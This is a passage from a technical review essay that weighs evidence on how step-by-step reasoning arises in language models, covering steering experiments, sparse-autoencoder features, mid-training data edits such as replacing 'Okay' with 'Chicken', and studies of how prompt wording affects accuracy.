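Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also teaches it new ones. If so, each side of the dispute is right about a different training method. The researchers acknowledge that recovery may instead be low after distillation because their method of finding vectors works less well there.

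The control experiments make it unlikely that just any disturbance would have helped. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, choosing the kind of reasoning at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrids worse than the base models.

It is less certain that the base models can reason on their own. The reasoning model chooses where to intervene and which kind of reasoning to use, based on its own processing of the problem. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, used so rarely, can't carry enough information to convey an answer, but a rough count doesn't support this. In a 500-token solution with 60 steered tokens and 15 vectors to choose from, the choices could carry more than 200 bits, and a three-digit answer needs about ten. The reasoning model wasn't trained to pass on answers this way,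 so it probably doesn't, but its guidance could still include a good deal of problem solving.

Recovery was also lower on harder problems. For the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, it was 88% and 94% on GSM8K but between 49% and 60% on the competition problems. Reinforcement learning may therefore have added something that a few fixed vectors can't reproduce. The base models also scored between 61% and 72% on these tests without steering, so they were almost certainly writing steps already. The experiment therefore helps explain how a model reasons well once it has started, but provides little evidence about why it starts.

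### A signal that only the tuned model acts on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied one kind of reasoning more closely. Reasoning models often backtrack, which means that they abandon an approach or a candidate answer and try another. The researchers collected solutions written by a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and marked where it backtracked. They gave the same text to the untuned Llama and computed

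v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation overall).

The best positions were about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence.

Adding this vector, taken from the base model, to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. It worked about as well as a vector taken from the reasoning model, and the two pointed in similar directions (their cosine similarity was about 0.74, where 1 means identical). But neither vector made the base model backtrack. The vector from the base model did not directly favor the word "wait" in the output, so the effect wasn't a simple boost to that word.

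The base model apparently represents something that tends to come before a change of mind, which would help it predict text in which people change their minds. Only the tuned model uses this signal to change its own course. In this case, later training connected an existing signal to a new behavior, which is between adding an ability and bringing out an existing one. This fits the work of Venhoff and colleagues, whose hybrid of the same two models closed essentially none of the accuracy gap.

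Ward and colleagues examined only one pair of models, and the signal only partly explains backtracking. It was present through much of the reasoning model's text, sometimes where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it.

### How untuned a base model is

All of this evidence depends on the base models not having already learned from tuning data. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs that some had. They gave base models mathematical questions in the template that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, in the template for Alibaba's Qwen-Math models, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, and with no template.

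Llama and DeepSeek models answered more of the questions when given a suitable template. Without one, they often continued the text instead of answering, as a pure text predictor might. Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, answered every question without a template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 with no template, 61.6% with four examples, 50.6% with the template that asked for steps, and 0.0% with DeepSeek's template.

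Telling this model to reason step by step lowered its score by 18 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had trained it on questions joined directly to their answers, since Alibaba's pretraining data included the kind of data used to train chat models. If so, the model had in effect already been instruction-tuned. This weakens the conclusions of Venhoff and colleagues, because all four of their models trained by reinforcement learning were built on Qwen2.5. These base models may be able to reason because Alibaba had already trained them on worked answers.

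DeepSeek-V3-Base is a better case because it was the least likely of the tested models to answer a question given without a template, although its training text included model-written answers. With DeepSeek's template, it solved problems and sometimes reconsidered its work before any reinforcement learning. In one reply it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking" and started again. R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

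Liu and colleagues also question whether the growing length of R1-Zero's replies shows that training taught it to reason more deeply. The training algorithm divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length. All else being equal, each token in a wrong 1,000-token attempt therefore receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in a wrong 100-token attempt receives. This can make wrong answers longer even if the model is not reasoning any better.

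### Two opening tokens in a model with open data

The best recent test uses OLMo-3, because its developers have released its training data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues looked for short openings that would make the untuned 7-billion-parameter model reason well. They listed openings the model was already fairly likely to write and chose the one after which its sampled answers agreed with each other most, so they needed no answer key. That opening was a period and a blank line followed by "Okay". Starting every reply with these two tokens raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75% without the added opening.

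The researchers then had one model write the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other write the rest.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Model after reinforcement learning | 43.7% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | Model after reinforcement learning | 75.1% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | Base model | 77.7% |

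Nearly all the improvement came from the opening. In terms of the earlier formula, reinforcement learning had raised p(c | x) for good openings and left p(y | x, c) almost unchanged. This result is the strongest evidence for the bringing-out view, and it is more direct than the steering experiments because the reasoning model guides only the first few words. Starting the first or second paragraph with "Okay" nearly doubled accuracy, but starting a later paragraph with it lowered accuracy.

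However, OLMo-3 had been through mid-training on reasoning written by other models, and 83% of those texts opened with "Okay". To test whether this data made the word effective, Wang, Dravid and colleagues went back to the model from the end of general pretraining. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of the mid-training text and trained the model on it. Accuracy after the opening word "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. Given that opening, a model trained on the original text tended to invent a problem about chicken nuggets, whereas the retrained model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem it was given.

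Very little data was enough to create such a link. Reasoning written by other models made up 0.55% of the final training text for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Changing "Okay" to "Chicken" in about 1,500 places in a set of 1.7 million documents raised the model's accuracy after the word "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%.

In a similar experiment, the researchers replaced the instruction "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in OLMo-3's mid-training text. This time they put the phrase in the prompt and let the model begin its own reply. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

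| Instruction in the prompt | Original training text | Edited training text |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Think duck duck goose | 6.4% | 16.5% |

This is close to the experiment needed to test the kind-of-text view. A meaningless phrase became as useful as the real one, so an instruction doesn't need to describe reasoning to produce it. The real phrase also kept its effect after the researchers removed it from mid-training, presumably because it had appeared in the general pretraining text. The scores are low, though, because the researchers used only a tenth of the usual mid-training text. They measured accuracy, which doesn't directly show whether the model began to write steps. Accuracy without any chosen opening also rose after the edits to "okay", and the experiment did not establish why, so small differences in the table mean little.

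Reinforcement learning brought out a way of reasoning that the base model already had, but mid-training on other models' reasoning had helped to put it there. "Okay" already improved accuracy at the end of general pretraining, and the advantage grew during mid-training. The model's most likely continuation also changed from "Okay, so I'm not sure" before mid-training to "Okay, let's see" afterward.

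The researchers found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. The same base model did not backtrack when Ward and colleagues steered it, and it gained nothing in the hybrid. Yet it scored 45.6% on GSM8K in the tests by Venhoff and colleagues, so it could solve some word problems. The dispute may therefore concern two abilities. Large base models seem to learn to write ordinary worked solutions from human text, as GPT-3 did by 2020. The long deliberation of reasoning models, in which they check their work and change approach, seems to depend much more on whether their training included text of that kind.

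### What would settle the dispute

A useful test would be to train a base model with the size and training methods of a current model, but only on text from before 2022, so that it could not learn from later models' chains of thought. If it wrote long, self-correcting solutions when told to reason step by step, human text would be enough to teach them. GPT-3 and PaLM already come close to this test for short solutions. Testing the new model would also show whether GPT-3 responded weakly to the instruction because of its text or because of its limited training.

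Old text still contains textbooks and homework answers, so a stricter test would filter out worked solutions as well. Researchers could train one model on the filtered text and another on text with the same amount of other material removed. They would then give both models the instruction and, in a separate test, an opening such as "First, we need to find". If ordinary text teaches connections, the filtered model should rarely start a solution on its own but should continue one sensibly, because it would still know the individual steps. If models only copy the form of worked solutions, the filtered model should fail at both.

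Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, ran a small version of such an experiment. They trained a one-layer transformer on how eight relations change 64 possible states. The training data showed every change on its own, but only some changes also appeared inside a chain of reasoning. A model trained on a mixture of single changes and chains did better than one trained on either alone when tested on chains that used the remaining changes. This suggests that some examples of connected reasoning help a model use facts it has only seen separately. A filtered model might therefore have learned the individual steps but still combine them poorly.

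It would also help to measure how much later training the filtered model needs to regain its reasoning. If a few hundred worked solutions restored it on unrelated tasks, tuning would mostly be bringing out an existing ability, whereas if it took billions of tokens, tuning would be installing a new one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that training after pretraining fails to teach a truly missing skill unless it lasts about as long as pretraining did. In its 8-billion-parameter models, even the simplest kind of reasoning from two facts without written steps began to appear only after a trillion tokens. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens ways of reasoning that a base model already has, though prolonged training can expand them.

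The filter is the obstacle, because solutions appear in forum posts, program comments and recipes as well as in textbooks, and those that leave out the word "step" are hard to detect. In the "chicken" experiment, about 1,500 edits were enough to change what a word did, so even a small share of missed solutions could matter. Researchers would need to measure what the filter had missed before concluding that a model had learned to reason without examples.

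## Whether the instruction turns on a distinct internal state

Telling a model to reason in steps must change something inside it, but researchers disagree about what. The instruction "Let's think step by step" may put the model into an internal state that other prompts can also produce, and that state may go on shaping the reply. Or the instruction may only make openings such as "Let" or "To" more likely, and the model then continues from there.

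Any change in the first word of the model's response must come from a change in its activations, so finding that the activations change doesn't settle whether the instruction turns on a distinct internal state. The same state would have to appear across different wordings and tasks, and it would have to affect more than the first few words.

### Splitting activations into features

Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. An activation h may contain several thousand numbers, and a single one rarely corresponds to anything a person can name. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that describes h as a combination of a few items from a much longer list. It computes

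z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The function φ sets weak entries to zero, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from the features that remain. Researchers train the network on activations from a large body of text by minimizing

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (a penalty on active features).

Some versions use a fixed limit on the number of active features instead of a penalty. The ones that He and colleagues trained for two Qwen models allow 192 per token. A feature might be active mainly on computer code or on the names of cities. But the training rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so nothing guarantees that a feature corresponds to a single property. Researchers label a feature by looking at when it is active.

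### One feature raised at the first token

He and colleagues used such features to look for the trigger of step-by-step reasoning. They ran each model on 1,000 GSM8K training questions with two prompts, one asking for the answer without explanations and the other asking the model to think step by step. For each feature k, they compared the average strength at the first generation step, when the model is about to choose the first word of its reply:

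Δz_k = (average with the instruction) − (average with the direct prompt).

The researchers took the features with the largest differences as candidates. They raised each candidate in turn while the model was answering the direct prompt, and kept those that consistently improved the results. They used one feature for each Llama model, five for each Qwen model and ten for each Gemma model.

To raise a feature, they took its value before φ and added α times its average size, with α between 15 and 70. They then replaced the activation h with

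h + (ĥ_raised − ĥ).

The reconstruction errors cancel out in the difference, which leaves only the effect of the raised feature. The intervention was made at one layer and only at the first generation step. The model wrote the rest of its reply without further intervention, under a prompt that still asked for just the answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and average reply length.

| Model | Direct | Direct, features raised | Instruction | Tokens, features raised | Tokens, instruction |
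|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 83 | 234 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 53 | 268 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 357 | 400 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 141 | 421 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 243 | 193 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 101 | 181 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, raising one feature for one step gave 89% of the gain from the instruction. Raising randomly chosen features gave an average accuracy of only 26.1%. A simpler method, which adds the average difference between activations under the two prompts without any autoencoder, reached 68.4% in this model but only 16.2% in Gemma-3-4B, and had no effect in Qwen3-4B. The features also helped on logic puzzles about the order of three objects, which were not used to choose the features. The gain there was smaller, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 50.8% to 61.6%,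 compared with 77.2% with the instruction.

All six models were already instruction-tuned, and the features may have acquired their effect during that training. The experiment therefore can't show that training on ordinary text produces such a trigger. Repeating it on base models would help. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein used a suitable technique on two Pythia models without instruction tuning, copying features from runs with steps into runs without them.

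The two prompts also differed in more than the instruction. The longer one called the model a logical reasoning assistant, listed three stages of a solution and specified the wording of the final sentence. For the Qwen models, the built-in reasoning mode was on with the longer prompt and off with the direct one. The candidate features are therefore ones that respond to these differences combined.

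### Suppressing the features and changing the wording

If the instruction works through these features, removing them should undo its effect. He et al. subtracted the contributions of 25 features from Qwen3-4B's activations throughout the prompt and the reply. Accuracy with the instruction fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on the logic puzzles. Both are far below the 34.5% and 83.2% the model scored when answering directly, so the intervention did more than switch off step-by-step reasoning.

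The replies also stayed long, averaging 479 tokens on GSM8K, up from 421 before the intervention. The model apparently still started writing at length, but what it wrote was worse. The features may therefore affect whether the steps are sound, or the intervention may have damaged some more general ability, but there is no sign that the model needs the features to start writing out steps. Removing 25 random features would have shown how much of the loss was general damage, but the researchers report a random control only for increasing feature activations.

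*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes similar damage in a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Suppressing the model's most active features disrupted the formatting of formulas and final answers, and made its reasoning longer but less informative. The paper concludes that reasoning depends on many coordinated features "rather than a standalone reasoning module".

Rewording the instruction gives better evidence for a common trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, requests to explain the answer, to solve the problem carefully or to think before answering all activated the same feature, some more strongly than the step-by-step instruction did. He and colleagues told the model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Next", but without calculating anything. This activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did, so the feature doesn't simply track whether text looks like a worked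 solution.

The feature could still be tracking only a difference in the opening word. When the researchers amplified the feature, the most likely first token changed from a dollar sign or a number, such as 16, to "Let". A restatement that the model was told to write probably begins with "First", so a feature that only favored "Let" might also pass this test.

Two further results are evidence against the idea that the instruction always turns on a single internal state. On 200 GSM8K questions, the feature's peak strength early in the reply averaged 0.10 with the instruction and 0.01 without it, but its correlation with the type of prompt was only 0.14, so the prompt accounts for about 2% of the variation. With the instruction, the standard deviation was 0.41, four times the mean, which suggests that the feature was close to zero in most replies and strong in a few. Raising the feature far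 above its usual level is enough to start step-by-step reasoning, but the instruction may usually start that reasoning some other way.

The candidate features also depended on the questions used to find them. He and colleagues repeated the search on the logic puzzles and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Judging by the overlap scores they report, the 25 strongest candidates from GSM8K shared five features with the 25 from GPQA and four with the 25 from the logic puzzles. GPQA and the logic puzzles shared 11. Features found on GPQA still improved accuracy on GSM8K and the logic puzzles, so different features can have much the same effect.

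### A probable length limit on GPQA

On GPQA itself, neither the instruction nor the raised features seemed to help. Llama-3.3-70B scored 41.9% when it answered directly and 19.7% with the instruction. He et al. infer that the questions don't depend much on multi-step reasoning, but an output limit more likely explains the result.

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Five of the six models scored below that with the instruction. Qwen3-4B scored 18.8%, and its replies averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12. Replies to questions of varying difficulty are unlikely to be so similar in length unless something cut them off. The paper doesn't state a limit, but one of 512 tokens would produce this pattern, and a reply that stops before its answer counts as wrong.

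He and colleagues also tested a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose replies to GPQA questions with the instruction averaged 3,573 tokens. Steps did help this model, raising its accuracy from 34.3% to 42.9%. Raising the features gave 41.4%. The comparison between different models isn't exact, but it suggests that the others could have gained from steps with enough room to finish.

The same limit on reply length may have affected the GSM8K results. With the instruction, Qwen3-4B scored barely higher than Qwen3-0.6B, and their replies averaged 421 and 400 tokens, respectively. If some of those replies were cut off, the instruction would have scored better with a higher limit, and steering would have matched it less closely.

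### Features that a few words set off

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) doubt that this kind of feature represents reasoning at all. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, they argue that the preference for few active features favors verbal cues. Their simplified model of an activation during reasoning is

h = a · v₁ + b · g.

The direction v₁ stands for a cue that recurs in nearly all reasoning text, such as the word "wait". The random vector g stands for everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to another, and it varies evenly over k − 1 other directions. Suppose the penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values in z. Even an autoencoder that has found all the right directions then keeps the cue at strength a − λ/2 (or drops it, if a is smaller than λ/2). The share of the varied part that it keeps, measured by squared strength, is on average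 at most

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the cue keeps three quarters of its strength. The bound on how much of the varied part survives is 29% if that part has 25 directions and 1.4% if it has 100. With 100 directions, each typically has a strength of about 0.1, and the penalty sets any strength below 0.25 to zero.

This explains how a feature can separate reasoning from other text while representing only a word that is common in reasoning. But the theorem doesn't require the stable part to be verbal. If a model had an internal signal marking the start of a worked solution, that signal could also take up a single direction, and by the same argument the autoencoder would keep it.

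The case therefore depends on the experiments. Ma and colleagues split chains of thought and ordinary web text into 64-token pieces. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each piece and computed Cohen's d, the difference between the two kinds of text in average highest activation, divided by the pooled standard deviation. They did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and set of reasoning texts, and kept the 100 features with the largest d in each.

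They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into the web text. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the configuration. This count includes weak effects (d of at least 0.2) and uses whichever way of inserting the words had the strongest effect. In the 14 configurations of the main experiment, the effect was large (d of at least 0.8) for between 23% and 66% of the features.

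Ma and colleagues took 248 features that had not responded to inserted words and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro guess what activated each one and write counterexamples. For every feature, Gemini produced text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. Many of the features responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". None of the 248 met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning feature, which must be active whenever a text contains reasoning, however it is worded, and inactive otherwise.

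Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test on Gemma-3-12B in which they raised three of the features one at a time. None of these changes improved accuracy. Accuracy on AIME problems was 26.7% before steering and 26.7%, 20.0% and 10.0% afterward. On GPQA, it fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. They describe these results as minimal changes or degradations, but the larger falls suggest that the intervention disrupted the model.

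### Why the two studies can both be right

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two groups chose their features differently and tested them for different things.

| | He and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts compared | Replies to the same questions with two prompts | Chains of thought and ordinary web text |
| Where they measured features | The first generation step | The highest value in 64 tokens |
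| How they chose features | Largest difference, then better results when raised | Largest difference only |
| Main test | Does raising the feature make the model reason? | Is the feature active only when a text contains reasoning? |

Both groups studied the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models, but at different layers, so they never examined the same features. He and colleagues selected features by their effect, so they would have discarded one that is active on "wait" but does nothing when raised. Ma and colleagues' definition of a reasoning feature excludes one that responds to "Let's break down", but raising that feature at the start of a reply could well make a model write those words and then break the problem down.

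The steering results are also consistent with each other. A model is unlikely to score 26.7% on AIME problems without written steps, so Gemma-3-12B was probably already reasoning before Ma and colleagues intervened, which left nothing for the intervention to trigger. When He and colleagues raised their features in models that already had the instruction, they also found little benefit. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 79.3% to 84.1% on GSM8K.

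Together, the studies suggest that models have an internal trigger for step-by-step reasoning, but not that they represent reasoning internally. It is unclear whether the trigger does more than determine the opening words of the response.

### Trained vectors that favor "To" and "Step"

Some of the best evidence on opening words comes from vectors trained with reinforcement learning, without an autoencoder. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's parameters, added one vector to the output of one layer at every token, and trained only that vector, rewarding correct answers. Sampled replies from the unmodified Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six sets of mathematics problems, and full reinforcement learning raised this to 43.8%. A vector at the last layer alone raised it to 29.4%, about half the gain from full reinforcement learning.

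No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B it mainly favored "To", and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it favored "Step", in both cases mostly as the first token of the reply. When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the unmodified Qwen model's replies, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector and roughly a third of the gain from full training. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the vector didn't match any single token closely.

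One short word can therefore produce much of the improvement, at least in a model that Alibaba may already have trained on answered questions. But vectors at some middle layers reached about 40% and worked differently. By the end of the network, the shifts they caused had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the shift from the last-layer vector, while the earlier layers' shifts had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. The vector at the second-to-last layer also favored "To", but later in the reply it favored words like "calculations" over "solution", as well as line breaks before formulas. Because these vectors act at every token, they show that good reasoning takes more than a good opening, but not that an instruction sets up a lasting state.

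Sinii and colleagues also transferred sets of vectors, one per layer, between related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, compared with 28% for transfer in the other direction. Instruction tuning thus seems to preserve much of what the base model's vectors act on.

Other experiments tie a reply's first token to how the rest of it unfolds. *Mid-Think* (2026) reports that in models that can answer with or without a reasoning phase, the reasoning mode depends largely on the word "Okay". In *Beyond the Opening* (2026), chains of thought on GSM8K were longer when they began with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First", even when researchers forced each opening on the same questions. Longer chains are not always better. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), openings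 such as "Okay" improved performance by up to 60% on arithmetic with counterfactual rules, while "To" worked better on problems that needed less reasoning. In the last two studies, the models were already reasoning, so the word affected what kind of chain they wrote rather than whether they wrote one.

### How steps continue once they have begun

A trigger at the first token doesn't explain how a model keeps its place in a long solution. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) found a mechanism for this in small transformers trained from scratch, with two layers and one attention head per layer. In one task, parity, the model reads a string of binary digits followed by an end mark. For each digit, it then writes 1 if the number of ones up to and including that digit is odd, and 0 if it is even.

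For the input 1 0 1 1, the steps are 1, 1, 0, 1. Suppose the model has written the first two and needs the third. Counting from the first digit, the end mark is at position 5 and the latest step at position 7. The first layer's head retrieves the position of the end mark, and the model computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The second layer's head then retrieves the third input digit, which is 1. The latest written step is also 1, and the rest of the layer combines the two to give 0. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. In general, it computes

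sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the t-th input, sₜ₋₁ is the previous step and F is the rule for the task.

When the researchers blocked attention to the end mark or to the right input, accuracy fell nearly to chance. The mechanism could also be reused. After training a model to copy its input, they retrained only the part that computes F, and the model solved parity perfectly after fewer than 20 passes through the new data. Training first on a different arithmetic rule cut the total training needed for parity from about 1,000 passes to fewer than 300.

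So a transformer can learn a general procedure for taking the next step, separate from the content of that step. But the models could also solve parity in other ways, and they never had to choose between writing steps and answering directly, because every training example contained steps.

Large models seem less neatly organised. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied Llama-2 7B on questions about invented creatures, such as "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus. Is Max bright?" The prompt contained worked examples as well as the step-by-step instruction. The researchers divided the solution into ten small tasks, such as choosing a fact, copying it and drawing a conclusion. The attention heads used for different kinds of task largely overlapped, although the researchers had expected separate groups. The model kept over 90% of its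 accuracy with about 400 of its 1,024 heads.

Several attention heads in the second half of the network wrote the same answer at once. Their information came from the question, the steps the model had already written, and the worked examples, where the same invented word could have a different role. The written steps mattered most when the model had to draw a conclusion from two facts. When it only had to copy a fact, it mostly used the question.

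Pan and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that chain of thought puts a model into a "reasoning mode". The evidence supports this only in the sense that a model uses its own written steps when it has them. It doesn't identify a distinct internal state that an instruction turns on.

### Holding the first token fixed

Researchers could separate the two readings by raising He and colleagues' feature while choosing the first token themselves. Raising the feature at the first generation step changes the probabilities of the first token. It also alters numbers in the higher layers at that position, which attention can use when the model writes every later token. If only the first token matters, the altered numbers should make no difference once that token is fixed.

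A neutral first token would make the test sensitive. "The" could begin a direct answer, such as "The answer is 64", or an explanation, such as "The first glass costs $5", whereas "Let" nearly always begins an explanation.

| First token | Feature | If only the opening matters | If a lasting state matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let" | Not raised | Steps as good as with steering | Fewer or worse steps |
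| "Let" | Raised | The same steps | More or better steps |
| "The" | Not raised | Mostly direct answers | Mostly direct answers |
| "The" | Raised | Mostly direct answers | Mostly steps |

Both explanations may be partly right, and the same experiment could measure how much each contributes. If "Let" alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 60%, for instance, the word would account for 73% of the gain from steering. A stricter test would start every reply with the opening of an answer box, which Ariel and colleagues used to force direct answers, and then let the model continue without a length limit. If the model still wrote out its working when the feature was raised, the opening word could not be the cause.

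When He et al. raised the single Llama feature a step or more later, most of the effect disappeared. This fits the idea that the feature works by determining the first word. But direct replies often end after a few tokens, so a later intervention may come too late to change them.

The instruction also needs to be tested. Researchers could keep it in the prompt, suppress the feature only at the first generation step, and measure how often the model still starts reasoning in steps, as well as its accuracy. They would need to suppress random features as a control, test both base and tuned models, and set a token limit high enough for every reply to finish.

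Wang and colleagues trained an OLMo-3 model to treat "duck duck goose" as an instruction, and the ordinary phrase "step by step" still worked in that model. Comparing the two phrases would be another check. If both turn on a common internal state, they should activate the same features before the first word of the reply, even when the replies begin with different words.

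## How well the views predict the effects of wording, model size and task

The effect of a step-by-step instruction depends on its wording, the model and the task. Most of the views can explain some of this variation once the results are known, but they predict fewer results without extra assumptions.

### Instructive, misleading and irrelevant phrases

If an instruction indicates which kind of text the model should continue, the best phrases should be those much more common in worked solutions than in bare answers, whether or not they ask for reasoning. The same should hold if models copy the form of worked solutions. If later training taught models to respond with steps, phrases similar to those in the tuning data should work best. If the instruction switches on an internal state, phrases that activate the same features should have similar effects. The theories about computation and about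 connections in ordinary text predict nothing about wording except that a phrase can help only if useful steps follow it.

Kojima and colleagues tested 16 phrases on MultiArith, each at the start of text-davinci-002's answer. With no phrase, the model scored 17.7%.

| Phrase | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | Instructive | 78.7% |
| First, | Instructive | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | Instructive | 74.5% |
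| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | Instructive | 72.2% |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | Instructive | 70.8% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | Instructive | 70.3% |
| Let's think | Instructive | 57.5% |
| Before we dive into the answer, | Instructive | 55.7% |
| The answer is after the proof. | Instructive | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8% |
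| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misleading | 18.7% |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | Misleading | 16.7% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | Irrelevant | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1% |

Every instructive phrase did far better than every non-instructive one. This fits both the kind-of-text view and the simpler idea that the model does what the words mean. The result for "First," is more informative because the phrase asks for nothing and still scores within two points of the best one. It is a common way to begin an explanation but an unlikely start to an answer key.

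The differences among the instructive phrases are harder to interpret, because accuracy doesn't show whether a phrase started steps less often or started worse ones. If replies with steps were right 78.7% of the time and replies without them 17.7%, whatever the phrase, then "Let's think" started steps in 65% of replies. It might instead have started them every time but led to weaker reasoning.

Evidence from recent models suggests that wording matters mostly by affecting whether the model starts writing out steps. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of an instruction to give only the final answer. The share of long replies varied by at least 20 percentage points between versions in 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500, and in all of these models, accuracy rose with the share of long replies. When the researchers began the answer themselves and cut it short, the wording made almost no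 difference.

### Searching for a better phrase

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) describes an automatic search for better phrases. One model reads up to 20 earlier phrases with their scores and a few sample problems, then writes eight new phrases. A second model tries each new phrase on a small sample of GSM8K training questions, and the cycle repeats. The table shows the accuracy of the base version of PaLM 2-L on the test questions, with each phrase placed at the start of the answer.

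| Phrase | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% |
| Break this down. | 79.9% |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8% |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8% |
| Let's solve the problem together. | 60.5% |
| A longer sentence that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" | 58.8% |
| Let's work together to solve this problem step by step. | 49.4% |
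| No phrase | 34.0% |

The best phrase tells the model to take a breath, which it can't do, so the phrase's literal meaning can't explain its success. Meaning also doesn't explain why "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%, since it combines two phrases that scored 71.8% and 60.5%. The kind-of-text view could explain the low score if "Let's work together" appears more often in classroom talk than before finished solutions, but without counts from the training text, this is a guess made to fit the result.

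The ranking also changes with the task and the model. On MultiArith, the same base model did slightly better with "Let's solve the problem" (87.5%) than with "Let's think step by step" (85.7%), the reverse of their order on GSM8K. The instruction-tuned model text-bison scored 56.8% on GSM8K with no phrase and 68.5% with the best one found, a much narrower range than the base model's. The later-training view would predict this narrower range if tuning had already taught text-bison to write steps without being told.

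### Whether phrase frequency explains the ranking

Nobody seems to have counted how often each of these phrases comes before a worked solution and how often it comes before a bare answer. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, came close to such a count, but for other tasks. They suspected that prompts work better when they are more common in the training text. For a news-classification task, they searched the training text of Meta's OPT models for 108 prompts and found only nine. They therefore used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text of n tokens:

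perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

For the largest OPT model, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77 on news classification, so prompts with more familiar wording tended to do better. The correlations were slightly positive on film reviews and offensive tweets. *The language of prompting* (2023) reports many cases in which neither low perplexity nor common words predicted which prompts worked best.

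Perplexity is the wrong measure for testing the kind-of-text view, so these mixed results don't count for or against it. A phrase that is equally common in worked solutions and answer keys can have very low perplexity without indicating which of the two will follow.

The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the training text. Wang, Dravid and colleagues, who made "duck duck goose" work as an instruction, also reversed the effect of an opening word. They edited OLMo-3's mid-training text so that "Okay" came before short questions. When they then started the model's replies with "Okay", it wrote a new question instead of a solution, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0.2%, from 38.3% before the edit. The text that follows a phrase in training can therefore determine the phrase's effect.

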